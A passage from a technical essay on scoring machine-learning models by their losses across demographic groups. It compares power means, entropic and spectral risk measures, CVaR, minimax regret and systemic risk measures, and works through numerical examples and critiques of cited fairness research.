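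The problem comes from where the scale's zero is set. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* likens subtracting losses from a constant to measuring inequality among billionaires whose fortunes differ by a few dollars. For a loss with no upper limit, such as squared error, there is no obvious constant to use. Cousins shows that as the constant grows, every power mean approaches the ordinary mean, and the concern for worse-off groups disappears.

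Translation-invariant scores avoid this. An entropic or spectral measure ranks models the same way whether we record errors or accuracies, provided we also change the sign of the formula.

### Which property should go?

People who judge inequality by ratios have reason to use a power mean, even though that means giving up translation invariance. With p = 2, the power mean of error rates 0.01 and 0.05 is 20% above their average, while the power mean of 0.41 and 0.45 is only 0.1% above theirs.

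But when the exponent p is between 1 and 2, equalising losses among well-served groups can improve the score more than equalising them among badly served groups. Suppose four equal groups have losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60, and the developer can equalise either the first two at 0.15 or the last two at 0.55. At p = 1.5, equalising the first two improves the score about twice as much. The two changes are equally good at p = 2, and equalising the last two is better only when p is above 2. Sheriff and Maguire endorse the "diminishing transfer principle", under which a transfer matters more among the worse off. They write that their corrected index satisfies this principle, but it does so only for p above 2. The entropic measure satisfies it for every θ above zero.

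Label noise is a more practical reason to keep translation invariance. Suppose that 10% of the test labels are wrong, at random and at the same rate in every group. A true error rate of e then appears as 0.1 + 0.8e, so model A's losses appear to be 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.50, and model B's all appear to be 0.30.

| Score | A, correct labels | B, correct labels | A, noisy labels | B, noisy labels |
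|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, p = 2 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
| Entropic, θ = 3 | 0.252 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.300 |
| CVaR, β = ½ | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.300 |

The first two scores now rank A above B, although neither model has changed. This kind of noise multiplies all losses by one number and adds another, so a score needs both scale and translation invariance to guarantee that its ranking stays the same. CVaR and every other spectral measure have both properties, so CVaR still ranks B above A, and the others would also keep their original rankings.

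Dropping only scale invariance gives the entropic measure. Unlike power means, it works for losses that can be negative, such as minus the logarithm of a probability density.

That leaves separability, which has a classic defence in the case of a bank. Only one scenario will happen, so a scenario in which two portfolios lose the same amount gives no reason to prefer either. This defence doesn't apply to groups, because all of them bear their losses at once. A group that gets poor predictions may have a stronger complaint if everybody else gets good ones, and somebody who sees unfairness this way has no reason to accept separability. It is hard to find such a complaint behind CVaR's reversal, though, which happened because raising x pushed another group out of the worst half.

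Separability is also useful when data are missing. Suppose the developer has no test data for one group but knows that both models make the same predictions for its members. The developer can still rank the models with a separable score. With CVaR, the developer would first have to find out whether x is above or below 0.15, where the ranking in the example changes.

A ranking can violate separability over groups and still satisfy other independence axioms. In *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, Wei (2026) studies rankings of Lorenz curves, which show what fraction of a total goes to each fraction of the population, starting with the people who have least. One axiom requires that averaging two curves with the same third curve doesn't change their order, and another requires the same for averaging their inverses. Only the Gini ranking satisfies both axioms along with continuity and a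 preference for curves closer to equality. Because Lorenz curves record only relative shares, the theorem doesn't determine how a developer should weigh equality against a lower average loss.

For error rates on imperfectly labelled data, separability seems the best property to give up, ideally by using a spectral measure that gives every group some weight. If the labels are reliable, a measured rate of zero means no errors, and some groups are hard to test, a power mean with p above 2 is easier to defend.

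### Harsanyi and Rawls behind the veil

The mean and the maximum, the two ends of the scale, both have famous defenders. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that we should judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being each of its members. He thought a rational person in this position would choose the society with the highest average utility, which in terms of losses means the lowest mean loss. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be or how likely each position is. He argued in 1971 that they would make the worst position as good as possible, which means minimizing the maximum loss.

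Cousins turns the veil of ignorance into a game in which one player builds a world and an opponent then decides whom that player will become. The player's best strategy is to minimise the maximum loss if the opponent can choose anyone, and the mean loss if the opponent has to draw a person at random. In an intermediate case, the opponent has to use a fixed list of weights but can decide which group gets which weight, and the player's best strategy is to minimise a generalised Gini function. This is again the worst case over weightings, where Q is the set of weightings the opponent may choose.

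Robert Nozick criticised Rawls's rule as too averse to risk, and Harsanyi considered it unsuitable as a basis for morality. A person who always prepared for the worst outcome could never cross a road to get to a better job. For groups, the corresponding objection is that using the maximum loss justifies any sacrifice by better-off groups for the smallest gain to the worst-off one. Harsanyi's rule has the opposite fault, since the mean doesn't depend on who bears the losses.

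Cousins also considers a stricter transfer principle, under which some shift of loss from the worst-off group to the best-off group must improve the score. This excludes the mean, much as Williamson and Menon's aversity does. Requiring every order-preserving shift of loss from a worse-off group to a better-off one to improve the score also excludes the maximum, which doesn't change when the shift is between two groups that are both better off than the worst-off group.

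### A prediction loss is not a person's welfare

Harsanyi's rule averages utilities, and a model's loss is not a utility. Suppose the harm to a group grows with the square of its loss. Under Harsanyi's rule, we would then minimise the mean of the squared losses, which ranks models exactly as the power mean with p = 2 does. Every separable score in this section can be interpreted this way, with f(L) as the harm that a loss of L causes.

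The same formula has a second reading, in which harm is proportional to the error rate and f gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Both readings lead to the same choice of model. Under the first, a developer could try to estimate f by studying how errors affect people, but under the second, f expresses a moral judgement that no such study can settle.

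Estimates for one kind of harm may also be a poor guide to another. *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* reports a survey in which the average respondent would accept a 22% higher average health risk if everyone's risk were equal, but only a 5% lower average income if everyone's income were equal. A developer who took the exponent for a medical model from research on income would therefore probably choose one that is too low.

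The loss leaves out some of what matters to people. Suppose a lender's model makes no mistakes. It approves 90% of applicants in one group and 10% in another, and everyone it refuses would have defaulted. Both group losses are 0, so the model gets a perfect score under every aggregator, even though it refuses most of the second group. The 0-or-1 loss also counts approving someone who later defaults as an error, whether or not the loan made that person better off.

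Rawls's rule carries over least well from social welfare to model losses. It protects the people with the worst prospects in society as a whole, measured by goods such as income, rights and opportunities. Minimising the maximum group loss protects whichever group has the highest loss under the model. If a speech recogniser has an error rate of 0.30 for wealthy speakers of a rare dialect and 0.25 for poor speakers of a common one, minimising the maximum error rate helps the wealthy group first.

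The transfer principle also means something different for group losses. A government can take money from one person and give it to another, but *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that nobody can transfer a health risk this way. Wrong predictions can't be transferred either. For group losses, the principle only ranks two models whose losses happen to differ by such a transfer, and a developer may find that no model with the more equal losses exists.

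## How do the choice of groups, weights and baselines change the answer?

Every aggregator takes a list of group losses as input. A developer first has to decide who belongs to which group, how much weight each group gets, and whether a loss of 0.30 is equally bad for every group. Changing any of these decisions can reverse the ranking of two models, even if the aggregator stays the same. These decisions are easier for a bank, because the probabilities of its scenarios add up to 1 however finely it divides them, and a euro is worth the same in every scenario.

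### Splitting a group

Suppose a group's average loss is 0.30 because half its members average 0.10 and the other half average 0.50. If the developer lists the halves as separate groups, each with its own share, the population mean stays the same, but other scores can change. The table shows model A at three levels of detail.

| Score | One group: 0.20 | Two groups: 0.10, 0.30 | Four groups: 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 |
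|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| CVaR, β = ½ | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Entropic, θ = 10 | 0.200 | 0.243 | 0.367 |
| Maximum | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 75% quantile | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

Model B, with a loss of 0.25 for everyone, scores 0.250 throughout. Under the entropic measure, A therefore ranks above B if the developer uses two groups, but below B with four.

Splitting a group never lowers CVaR, because CVaR is the largest allowed weighted loss and every weighted loss that was possible before the split is still possible. Dividing each original group's weight among its parts in proportion to their shares keeps every part within its cap and leaves the weighted loss unchanged.

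The result holds for all law-invariant convex scores if the score applies to every list of personal losses and doesn't depend on who has which loss. For the two halves, swapping 0.10 and 0.50 leaves the score unchanged, and the average of the two orders is 0.30 for everyone in the group. Convexity then gives

R(0.30, 0.30, …) ≤ ½R(0.10, 0.50, …) + ½R(0.50, 0.10, …) = R(0.10, 0.50, …).

If the parts differ in size, we can cut the group into equal slices and average over all rotations of the slices. The proof doesn't use translation invariance, so it also covers power means with p ≥ 1.

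Both conditions matter. The quantile isn't convex, and in the table it falls from 0.300 to 0.100. Law invariance for one fixed set of groups isn't enough, since it can allow a score that uses only the first group's loss. If the first two groups have shares of 0.48 and 0.31 and losses of 0.10 and 0.50, that score is 0.257 when they are listed as one group and drops to 0.10 when they are split.

A developer who wants a good score therefore has a reason to keep the groups coarse, and two models' scores are comparable only if both use the same groups. Li and colleagues, who studied the warfarin data, make this choice explicit by asking the developer to name the attributes that define a subpopulation. In another test, they scored models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They first defined subpopulations by attributes such as each image's region and year. When they added the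 true land use, the worst-case loss rose considerably. It could not have fallen, since adding an attribute only splits the existing groups.

### Counting every group equally

Some developers weight all groups equally so that large groups don't dominate the score. Splitting a group can then change the score even if every person's predictions stay the same. For example, two groups with losses of 0.10 and 0.50 have an equally weighted average of 0.30. Splitting the first group into two parts, each with a loss of 0.10, lowers the average to (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50)/3 = 0.233. Splitting only the second group in the same way raises it to 0.367. The exception is the maximum group loss, which does not depend on how many groups have the same loss.

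One remedy is to give an initial set of groups equal weights and, if a group is later split, divide its weight among the parts in proportion to their size. The weights then act like population shares, so splitting a group can no longer lower a convex score of the kind described above. The choice of initial groups still needs a justification. If one group has 96% of the population and the other 4%, equal weights make each member of the small group count 24 times as much as a member of the large one.

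*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) discusses two further options for comparisons between subgroups. Weighting by sample size limits the influence of noisy estimates, while weighting by the inverse of sample size emphasises groups that are easy to overlook. For the groups of 96% and 4%, inverse weights give the small group 96% of the total, so each of its members counts 576 times as much as a member of the large group, a ratio few people would choose if they saw it stated.

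Population shares can depend on the model itself, so they are not always a neutral choice of weights. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study services whose users leave when they get bad predictions. Suppose 1,000 new users join each of two groups every month, and each group loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.50, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users. The average error rate is 0.167 over current users but 0.30 over the people who join. The first average makes the service look better than it is because many of the people it serves badly have left, and a model retrained on the remaining users will give the badly served group even less weight. Here it is better to weight the groups by their shares of new users.

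### Groups that overlap

So far everyone has belonged to exactly one group, but groups can also overlap. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to form groups from race and sex. The first gives four overlapping groups (white people, people of other races, men, and women), and the second gives four that don't overlap (white men, white women, men of other races, and women of other races).

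Overlapping groups can hide large differences. Suppose the four separate groups are equal in size and have these losses:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Other | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each race and each sex has a loss of 0.30, so a developer who checks only those groups finds no disparity. The maximum over the separate groups, however, is 0.50. It cannot be lower than the maximum over the overlapping groups, because each overlapping group's loss is an average of separate groups' losses.

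Weights also need care when groups overlap, because the groups' shares add up to more than 1. The maximum over groups is still a coherent score of the individual losses, because it is the worst case over a set of weightings of people, one for each group. With other aggregators, a person in three groups may count three times, and a person in none may not count at all.

Using every combination of attributes avoids both problems, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes give 1,024 groups, many of them too small to measure reliably.

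The choice of aggregator also matters more when there are more groups. Monnier and colleagues studied how researchers reduce many subgroup results to one fairness score, and found that most take the worst disparity by default. They divide the calculation into comparing subgroups with each other or with the mean, optionally weighting the differences, and combining them. To show what the default misses, they constructed four sets of subgroup rates that all run from 0.1 to 0.9 and so have the same largest gap. In one set, a single subgroup is far from three identical ones, while in another the rates are evenly spread.

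They then trained seven standard models on census data to predict income and compared how often each model recognised high earners in ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one measure. One model was the fairest when bias was measured by the largest gap, but the most biased when it was measured by the fraction of gaps above a threshold. In a separate test with random subgroup rates, the rank correlation between pairs of measures was 0.73 to 0.87 for four subgroups but only 0.49 to 0.79 for eight.

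Some of these measures also change when a group is split into two groups with the same rate. With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, there is one gap of 0.4. Splitting the first group into two, each with a rate of 0.1, gives three gaps of 0, 0.4 and 0.4. The sum of the gaps doubles, while the fraction of gaps above 0.3 falls from 1 to ⅔. Because the gaps are absolute differences, these measures also give the same result for three subgroups at 0.9 and one at 0.1 as for three at 0.1 and one at 0.9. An aggregator that includes the level of the losses, such as CVaR, would give different results for the two cases.

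In legal and social theory, intersectional discrimination is more than the sum of discrimination by race and discrimination by sex. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, question whether the usual measures detect it. The largest gap between groups, for example, does not show whether the effects of two attributes simply add up. Suppose white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women have losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The largest gap is 0.40, as in the table above. Being a woman adds 0.10 whatever the person's race, and not being white adds 0.30 whatever their sex, so the gap is the sum of the two effects. In the table, neither attribute has any effect on average, and the whole gap comes from their combination.

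### Groups nobody has recorded

A speech recogniser usually has no data on its users' race or native language, and its developer may not know which groups to worry about. We can still protect unknown groups by applying CVaR to individual losses. If the tail fraction is β, the CVaR is at least as high as the average loss of every subpopulation with a share of β or more.

To prove this, take a subpopulation with share s ≥ β. Its average loss is the expected loss under a weighting that gives each member 1/s times their usual weight and everyone else zero weight. Since 1/s is at most 1/β, this is one of the weightings that CVaR allows, and CVaR is the largest expected loss over all of them. No smaller upper bound holds for every subpopulation, because the worst-off fraction β of people is itself a subpopulation, and its average loss is the CVaR.

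Hashimoto and colleagues proposed protecting unknown groups this way, but with a different set of weightings. They measured how far a weighting q is from the actual probabilities p by the chi-square divergence, the average of (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)², and allowed every weighting with a divergence of at most (1/s − 1)², where s is the smallest group's share. They chose this set because it is easy to optimise over and did better in their tests than similar sets.

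The set is larger than it needs to be. For a group with share s, the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is 1/s for members and 0 for others, so the distance is

s(1/s − 1)² + (1 − s) = 1/s − 1,

which is less than (1/s − 1)² when s is below ½. (For a group that makes up more than half the population, the distance they allow is too short and the bound can fail. This does no harm in practice, since the smallest of several separate groups never exceeds half.) Suppose 10% of people have a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and the smallest group has a share of 20%. No group can have an average loss above 0.5, which is the CVaR, but the chi-square score is 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that the chi-square score is never below CVaR when both use the smallest group's share.

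*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) later gave a convex training procedure that controls the worst loss over all subpopulations of a given size.

How useful the bound is depends on how much losses vary within groups. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be tight when all members of a group have the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average contains a few people with very high losses. The 0-or-1 loss is the worst case. If a model is wrong about a fraction e of people, CVaR over individuals is e/β, or 1 if e is larger than β. At β = ¼, model A scores 0.80 and model B scores 1, although their worst groups have losses of 0.50 and 0.25 respectively. CVaR over individuals ranks A ahead because A makes fewer mistakes overall. With this loss, no choice of β ranks a model with more mistakes above one with fewer, so the score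 doesn't reflect who bears them. The worst subpopulation is selected only by whom the model got wrong, and those people may have nothing else in common.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions because the groups that need protection in those settings are known and may differ from the ones the method finds.

Li and colleagues take an approach between fixed groups and individuals. They first estimate the average loss of people with the same attributes, such as age, race and medical history, and then apply CVaR to those averages. If the attributes leave out the true answer, a subpopulation can't pick out only the patients for whom the model happened to be wrong. For the warfarin data, they split patients aged 50 or over by race and set β to the share of the smallest group, 5%. At that β, the worst-case loss of the models they tested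 was up to six times the average loss.

A developer who can't choose β can instead set the highest acceptable loss and ask how small a subpopulation can be before its loss might exceed that limit. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. With a limit of 0.30 and the four-group losses, the certificate is 50% for model A and about 57% for model C. It is zero for model B, since no subpopulation made up of these groups has a loss above 0.25.

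They also restate Kusuoka's theorem, with its mixtures of CVaRs, in terms of subpopulations of people. Each CVaR is the worst-case loss over subpopulations of at least a certain size, so a mixture averages these losses across several sizes. Where the theorem holds, choosing a law-invariant coherent score means deciding which subpopulation sizes to worry about, and how much.

### Is the worst tail just bad data?

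The people with the highest losses may be a badly served minority or people whose labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong and β is 10%, the mislabelled people can take up half the weight in CVaR over individuals. They will often be in the tail, because a good model's predictions for them won't match their wrong labels.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 people in the training set. Training on CVaR or the chi-square score gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group, and the accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 people with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both tail methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary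 training got only slightly worse, but the tail methods got much worse.

The flipped labels are the better evidence because they are known to be wrong. The 1,000 people removed earlier may have included some who were correctly labelled but for whom an ordinary model predicts poorly, and removing them would make the task easier for any method that focuses on the largest losses.

The same ambiguity affects the remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose. At each training step, their method discards a fraction ε of the data with the highest losses and applies the tail score to the rest. The developer has to set ε at least as high as the true fraction of bad data. If ε is 5%, a group that makes up 4% of the population could have the highest possible losses without affecting the score, as with value at risk. The score also stops being convex, because the highest losses get no weight while lower ones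 do. The remedy is safer when the groups of interest are much larger than ε. With ε at 5%, at least three quarters of a group with a 20% share remains.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that errors in the training data and later changes in the population need separate treatment. They warn that sets of weightings like CVaR's may amplify outliers. Their own set uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. For a class of models that includes logistic regression, the worst case over this set equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's coefficients, so the score gives no extra weight to the people with the highest losses. They prove that if an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the training data, the error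 in the resulting score grows only in proportion to √ε. However, a small group whose members differ greatly from everyone else may lie outside the set, so this method doesn't give the guarantee for unknown groups that CVaR does.

When the groups are known, averaging losses within each one removes much of the problem. If labels are wrong at random and at the same rate in every group, CVaR over group losses still ranks models correctly, as in the earlier example with 10% label noise. If the rate differs between groups, the group with the noisiest labels will look worst served even when the model is perfect.

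### Losses that no model can avoid

Some losses are unavoidable for one group but not for another, as with the illness that was harder to detect in one of two equal groups. Suppose again that no model can get the first group's loss below 0.30, but that the second group's loss could now be 0. Call these lowest possible losses the floors.

| | Group losses | Maximum | Excess over the floors | Largest excess |
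|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.30, 0.29 | 0.30 | 0, 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Model E | 0.31, 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.05 |

Choosing D over E prevents one error per hundred people in the first group but adds 24 per hundred in the second. D ranks better by the maximum, while E ranks better by the largest excess.

Decision theorists call the excess over the best achievable loss "regret", and minimax regret means choosing the model whose largest regret is lowest. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) recommends it because some populations are noisier than others. In the paper's example, one population always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A developer has to predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both, and the loss is the squared error.

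| Prediction | Loss, constant population | Loss, noisy population | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss gives 0.6, which is slightly better for the noisy population and much worse for the constant one. The coin toss causes most of the noisy population's loss, which no prediction can bring below 0.25.

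With fixed floors, minimax regret fits into the theory of convex measures. Let b be the list of floors. The largest excess is

the largest value of q·L − q·b over all weightings q,

which is the formula for a convex risk measure with the penalty q·b. A population mix that consists mostly of hard cases gets a large penalty, equal to the loss that would remain if every group had its own best model. The score is therefore monotone and gives no reward for levelling down. But it treats groups differently by design, so swapping the losses of two equal groups can change it.

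In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to known groups, including patients from hundreds of kidney transplant centres. They first train a separate model on each group and use its loss as that group's baseline, then train one model for all groups to minimise the largest excess over these baselines. They object to minimising the plain maximum loss because a group with a very high unavoidable loss can dominate it, leaving the other groups' losses with no effect on training.

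An alternative is to measure how much a model improves on a common baseline for each group, and maximise the smallest improvement. This avoids training a model for each group, but Mo and colleagues point out that the result then depends on choosing a reasonable baseline. It also may not solve the original problem. Suppose a simple baseline has losses of 0.40 and 0.50 on the two groups above. D improves on it by 0.10 and 0.21, and E by 0.09 and 0.45. D is chosen again because its smallest improvement is larger. For both models, the smallest improvement is on the first group, which has little room to improve.

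Minimax regret can also choose badly. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models whose losses on two populations are, with a small number of theirs set to 0.01:

| Model | Losses | Regrets | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0, 1 | 0, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| G | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.51, 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret chooses G. Agarwal and Zhang think H is arguably the right choice, and this is hard to dispute, since H lowers the second population's loss by 0.50 and raises the first's by only 0.01. Minimax regret prefers G partly because it measures the first population's regret from a loss of 0, which F achieves while failing completely on the second population, and partly because it counts only the larger of the two regrets. If we instead score each model by 0.9 × maximum regret + 0.1 × mean regret, with equal population shares, G gets 0.50 and H gets 0.48, so H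 is chosen.

The largest regret can also be hard to compute when a developer wants to consider only some population mixes, for instance those in which no group is more than twice its actual size. The regret on a mix q is q·L − V(q), where V(q) is the lowest loss that any single model achieves on that mix. V is the smallest of many linear functions, so it is concave, and the regret is a convex function of q. If every mix is allowed, the largest regret therefore occurs at a single group, and we only need to check each group. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, for models that learn from several data sources, finding the largest regret is NP-hard under general convex restrictions on the mixes. The paper replaces regret with a reward that is easier to optimise. For known groups, a simpler method is to subtract each group's own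 floor and apply CVaR to the excesses, which is no harder than ordinary CVaR once the floors are known.

The floors depend on which models and data the developer considers. In the example with predictions of 0.3 and 0.6, also allowing 0.1 and 0.5 would lower the floors from 0.04 and 0.26 to 0 and 0.25. More seriously, a floor may be high because of earlier neglect. Suppose the first group's floor is 0.30 only because hospitals don't record a blood test that would reveal the illness in its members. Model D then has no regret for this group, so minimax regret gives the developer no reason to ask for the test, although the raw loss of 0.30 does. A developer can use regret to choose between models trained on existing data, and raw group losses to decide where better data are needed.

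## Should risk be assessed within groups first or across them first?

So far each group has had a single, known loss, but that loss is often uncertain. A model that predicts demand for ambulances may be inaccurate for one district during floods and for another during heatwaves. The developer then has to combine losses over both scenarios and groups, and the score can depend on which are combined first.

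Suppose there are two groups of equal size and two equally likely scenarios. Three models, named after their patterns, have these losses for the first and second group:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Together | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Fixed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Using an average for one step and a maximum for the other gives four possible scores.

| First step | Second step | Turns | Together | Fixed |
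|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the groups | Worst scenario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst scenario for each group | Average the groups | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst group in each scenario | Average the scenarios | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average the scenarios for each group | Worst group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first two rows use the same operations in opposite order, but Turns scores 0.5 in one and 1 in the other. If the other operation is convex, averaging first never gives a higher score than averaging last, because the score of the average is at most the average of the scores. The same rule applies to the last two rows, with groups and scenarios swapped.

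A score that treats the groups alike and combines them first gives Turns and Fixed the same value, because one group loses 1 in every scenario of both models. Its value therefore does not depend on whether the same group always bears the loss. A score that first assesses each group with a law-invariant measure gives Turns and Together the same value, because each group has an even chance of losing 1 in both models, so its value does not depend on whether the groups lose at the same time.

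### Systemic risk in finance

Financial supervisors face this choice when they assess the risk of a whole banking system. A systemic risk measure turns the losses of many firms in many scenarios into one number. *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013) proposes axioms for such measures. It keeps monotonicity, positive homogeneity and convexity, but drops translation invariance so that the theory covers the price of deposit insurance. If every firm's loss falls by one euro, that price need not fall by a matching amount.

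Their main new axiom is preference consistency. Call the list of all firms' losses in one scenario a profile. To compare two profiles, we suppose that each in turn occurs in every scenario, and compare the resulting scores. If one economy's profile is at least as bad as another's in every scenario, the axiom requires its overall score to be at least as high.

With this axiom, every systemic risk measure splits into two parts. An aggregation function first combines the firms' losses within each scenario, and a single-firm risk measure then assesses the combined loss across scenarios. To see why, let Λ(x) be the score of an economy that has profile x in every scenario. If two economies have the same Λ in each scenario, preference consistency implies that each economy's overall score is at least as high as the other's, so the two scores are equal. So the overall score depends only on the list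 of Λ values, and the rule that turns that list into a number is the single-firm measure. Chen and colleagues need a second convexity axiom to make this rule convex. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) extends the split to measures that need not be convex.

Assessing each group first can violate preference consistency. A model that gives both groups a loss of 0.6 in both scenarios scores 0.6. Turns, in the second row of the table, has the profiles (0, 1) and (1, 0), which score only 0.5 each when they occur in every scenario. The axiom therefore requires Turns to score at most 0.6, but it scores 1.

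The axiom is reasonable for a supervisor, since only one scenario will happen. But when applied to groups, it excludes the common view that it is fairer for groups to take turns bearing the loss than for one group to bear it every time. The fourth row expresses this view, and it too violates the axiom.

### Can one firm's gain cover another's loss?

The simplest aggregation function adds up all profits and losses. Chen and colleagues object that this treats the economy as one portfolio, although a supervisor usually can't make one firm's owners pay for another firm's losses. If one bank loses 100 million and another gains 100 million, the total is zero, but the first bank may still fail. A function that adds up only the losses gives 100 million. Neither function distinguishes one bank losing 100 million from ten banks losing 10 million each, so a supervisor who cares about the difference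 needs another function.

Error rates are never negative, so counting only losses makes no difference for groups. But an average still lets very good predictions for one group offset bad ones for another. A developer who objects to this can combine the groups first, using a maximum or CVaR, as in the third row.

Capital can be added before or after losses are aggregated, and the order can change how much is needed. Suppose one firm loses 10 million and pays 10 million less on its debt to a second firm, which then pays 10 million less to its own creditors. The shortfalls total 20 million, but giving the first firm 10 million in advance prevents both. *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* (2016) calls measures that add capital after aggregation "insensitive" and those that add it to individual firms beforehand "sensitive". *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance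 Sets* (2015) also lets each firm's share of the capital depend on the scenario. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) defines the measure as a set of acceptable allocations, since different ways of dividing the capital can make the system safe.

*Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2020) calls the second method "first allocate and then aggregate". Despite the name, the supervisor applies a single risk test to the combined system rather than assessing each firm's risk first. *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (2021) proves that most relevant measures of this kind fit into an axiomatic framework that starts with aggregation.

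### A risk measure for each unit, and another for the system

Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, do assess each unit first. If the units have uncertain losses L₁, …, Lₘ, the system's score is

R₀(R₁(L₁), …, Rₘ(Lₘ)).

Each Rᵢ assesses one unit over its possible outcomes, and R₀ treats the m results as a loss vector, with a weight for each unit. If all these measures are coherent, so is the composite:

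- *Monotonicity.* Raising a unit's losses can't lower its own score, and raising a unit's score can't lower R₀.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding c to every loss of every unit adds c to each unit's score, and therefore c to the total.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Doubling every loss doubles each unit's score, and therefore the total.
- *Convexity.* For a mixture of two systems, each unit's score is at most the mixture of its two scores. R₀ is monotone, so replacing the former by the latter can't lower the total, and R₀'s own convexity does the rest.

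The convexity argument needs R₀ to be monotone as well as convex. An outer score that penalises gaps between groups too heavily, such as the mean plus two standard deviations, is not monotone, so the combined measure may not be convex.

Since the composite is coherent, it is a worst-case weighted average over a set of weightings. An outcome's weight is its weight within its unit times the unit's weight in R₀. With CVaR over the worst half at both steps, an outcome can count at most four times as much as it does in the mean.

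Almen and Dentcheva recommend assessing risk within groups first when units don't want to share their data, since each can report its score alone, or when risk should be spread fairly. They test this on a simulated disaster with five relief depots, which receive supplies before anyone knows where the disaster will strike. Each depot's score is its mean cost plus half the upper semideviation. With ten scenarios, minimising the average of the depots' scores gives scores between 6.27 and 20.49, with an average of 11.90. Minimising that average plus half the upper semideviation across depots lowers the highest score to 13.67, but raises the lowest to 11.03 and the average to 12.35.

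The system's score is then 12.48, as in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 12.615, which we get by adding the full semideviation instead of half. Averaging the depots' costs within each scenario first gives 11.36, which is below 11.90, as convexity requires. With 100 scenarios, equalising the depots barely raises their average score. All five score 13.79, compared with an average of 13.74 before.

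### From depots to groups of people

In 2026, Dentcheva and Tian applied a three-level version of this construction to classifiers. The first level assesses the losses of people with the same true label and group, such as women with high incomes. The second combines the groups that share a label, and the third combines the labels. All three use the mean plus a multiple of the upper semideviation.

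The first level keeps information that group averages lose. Suppose everyone in one group has a squared error of 0.3, while in another group 80% of people have 0.1 and 20% have 1.1. Both averages are 0.3, but at a multiple of 1 the first group scores 0.3 and the second 0.46. Dentcheva and Tian also claim that their approach results in individual fairness within each group, which in the sense they cite means treating similar people similarly. A penalty on high losses encourages more even losses, but it doesn't guarantee that two similar people get similar predictions.

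Their equation 6 rewrites the penalty as a sum of differences between pairs of units, which is wrong for three or more units. If three equally weighted units score 0, 1 and 2, their mean is 1 and only the last unit exceeds it, by 1, so the upper semideviation is ⅓.

| Formula, with a multiple of 1 | Penalty | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 3/9 | 1.33 |
| First pairwise form | 4/9 | 1.44 |
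| Second pairwise form, as printed | 8/9 | 1.89 |

The first pairwise form averages the positive differences between units, whereas the semideviation averages each unit's differences from all the units and keeps the result only if it is positive. The two are equal when there are two units. With more units, the first pairwise form is still coherent at a multiple of 1, because it equals the expected higher score of two randomly chosen units. The second form counts each pair twice and can reward levelling down. It gives 1.08 when 90% of people have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, but only 1 when everyone has a loss of 1. The training method uses worst-case weightings instead of this formula, so the error need not have affected the experiments.

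### Tests with wrong labels and little data

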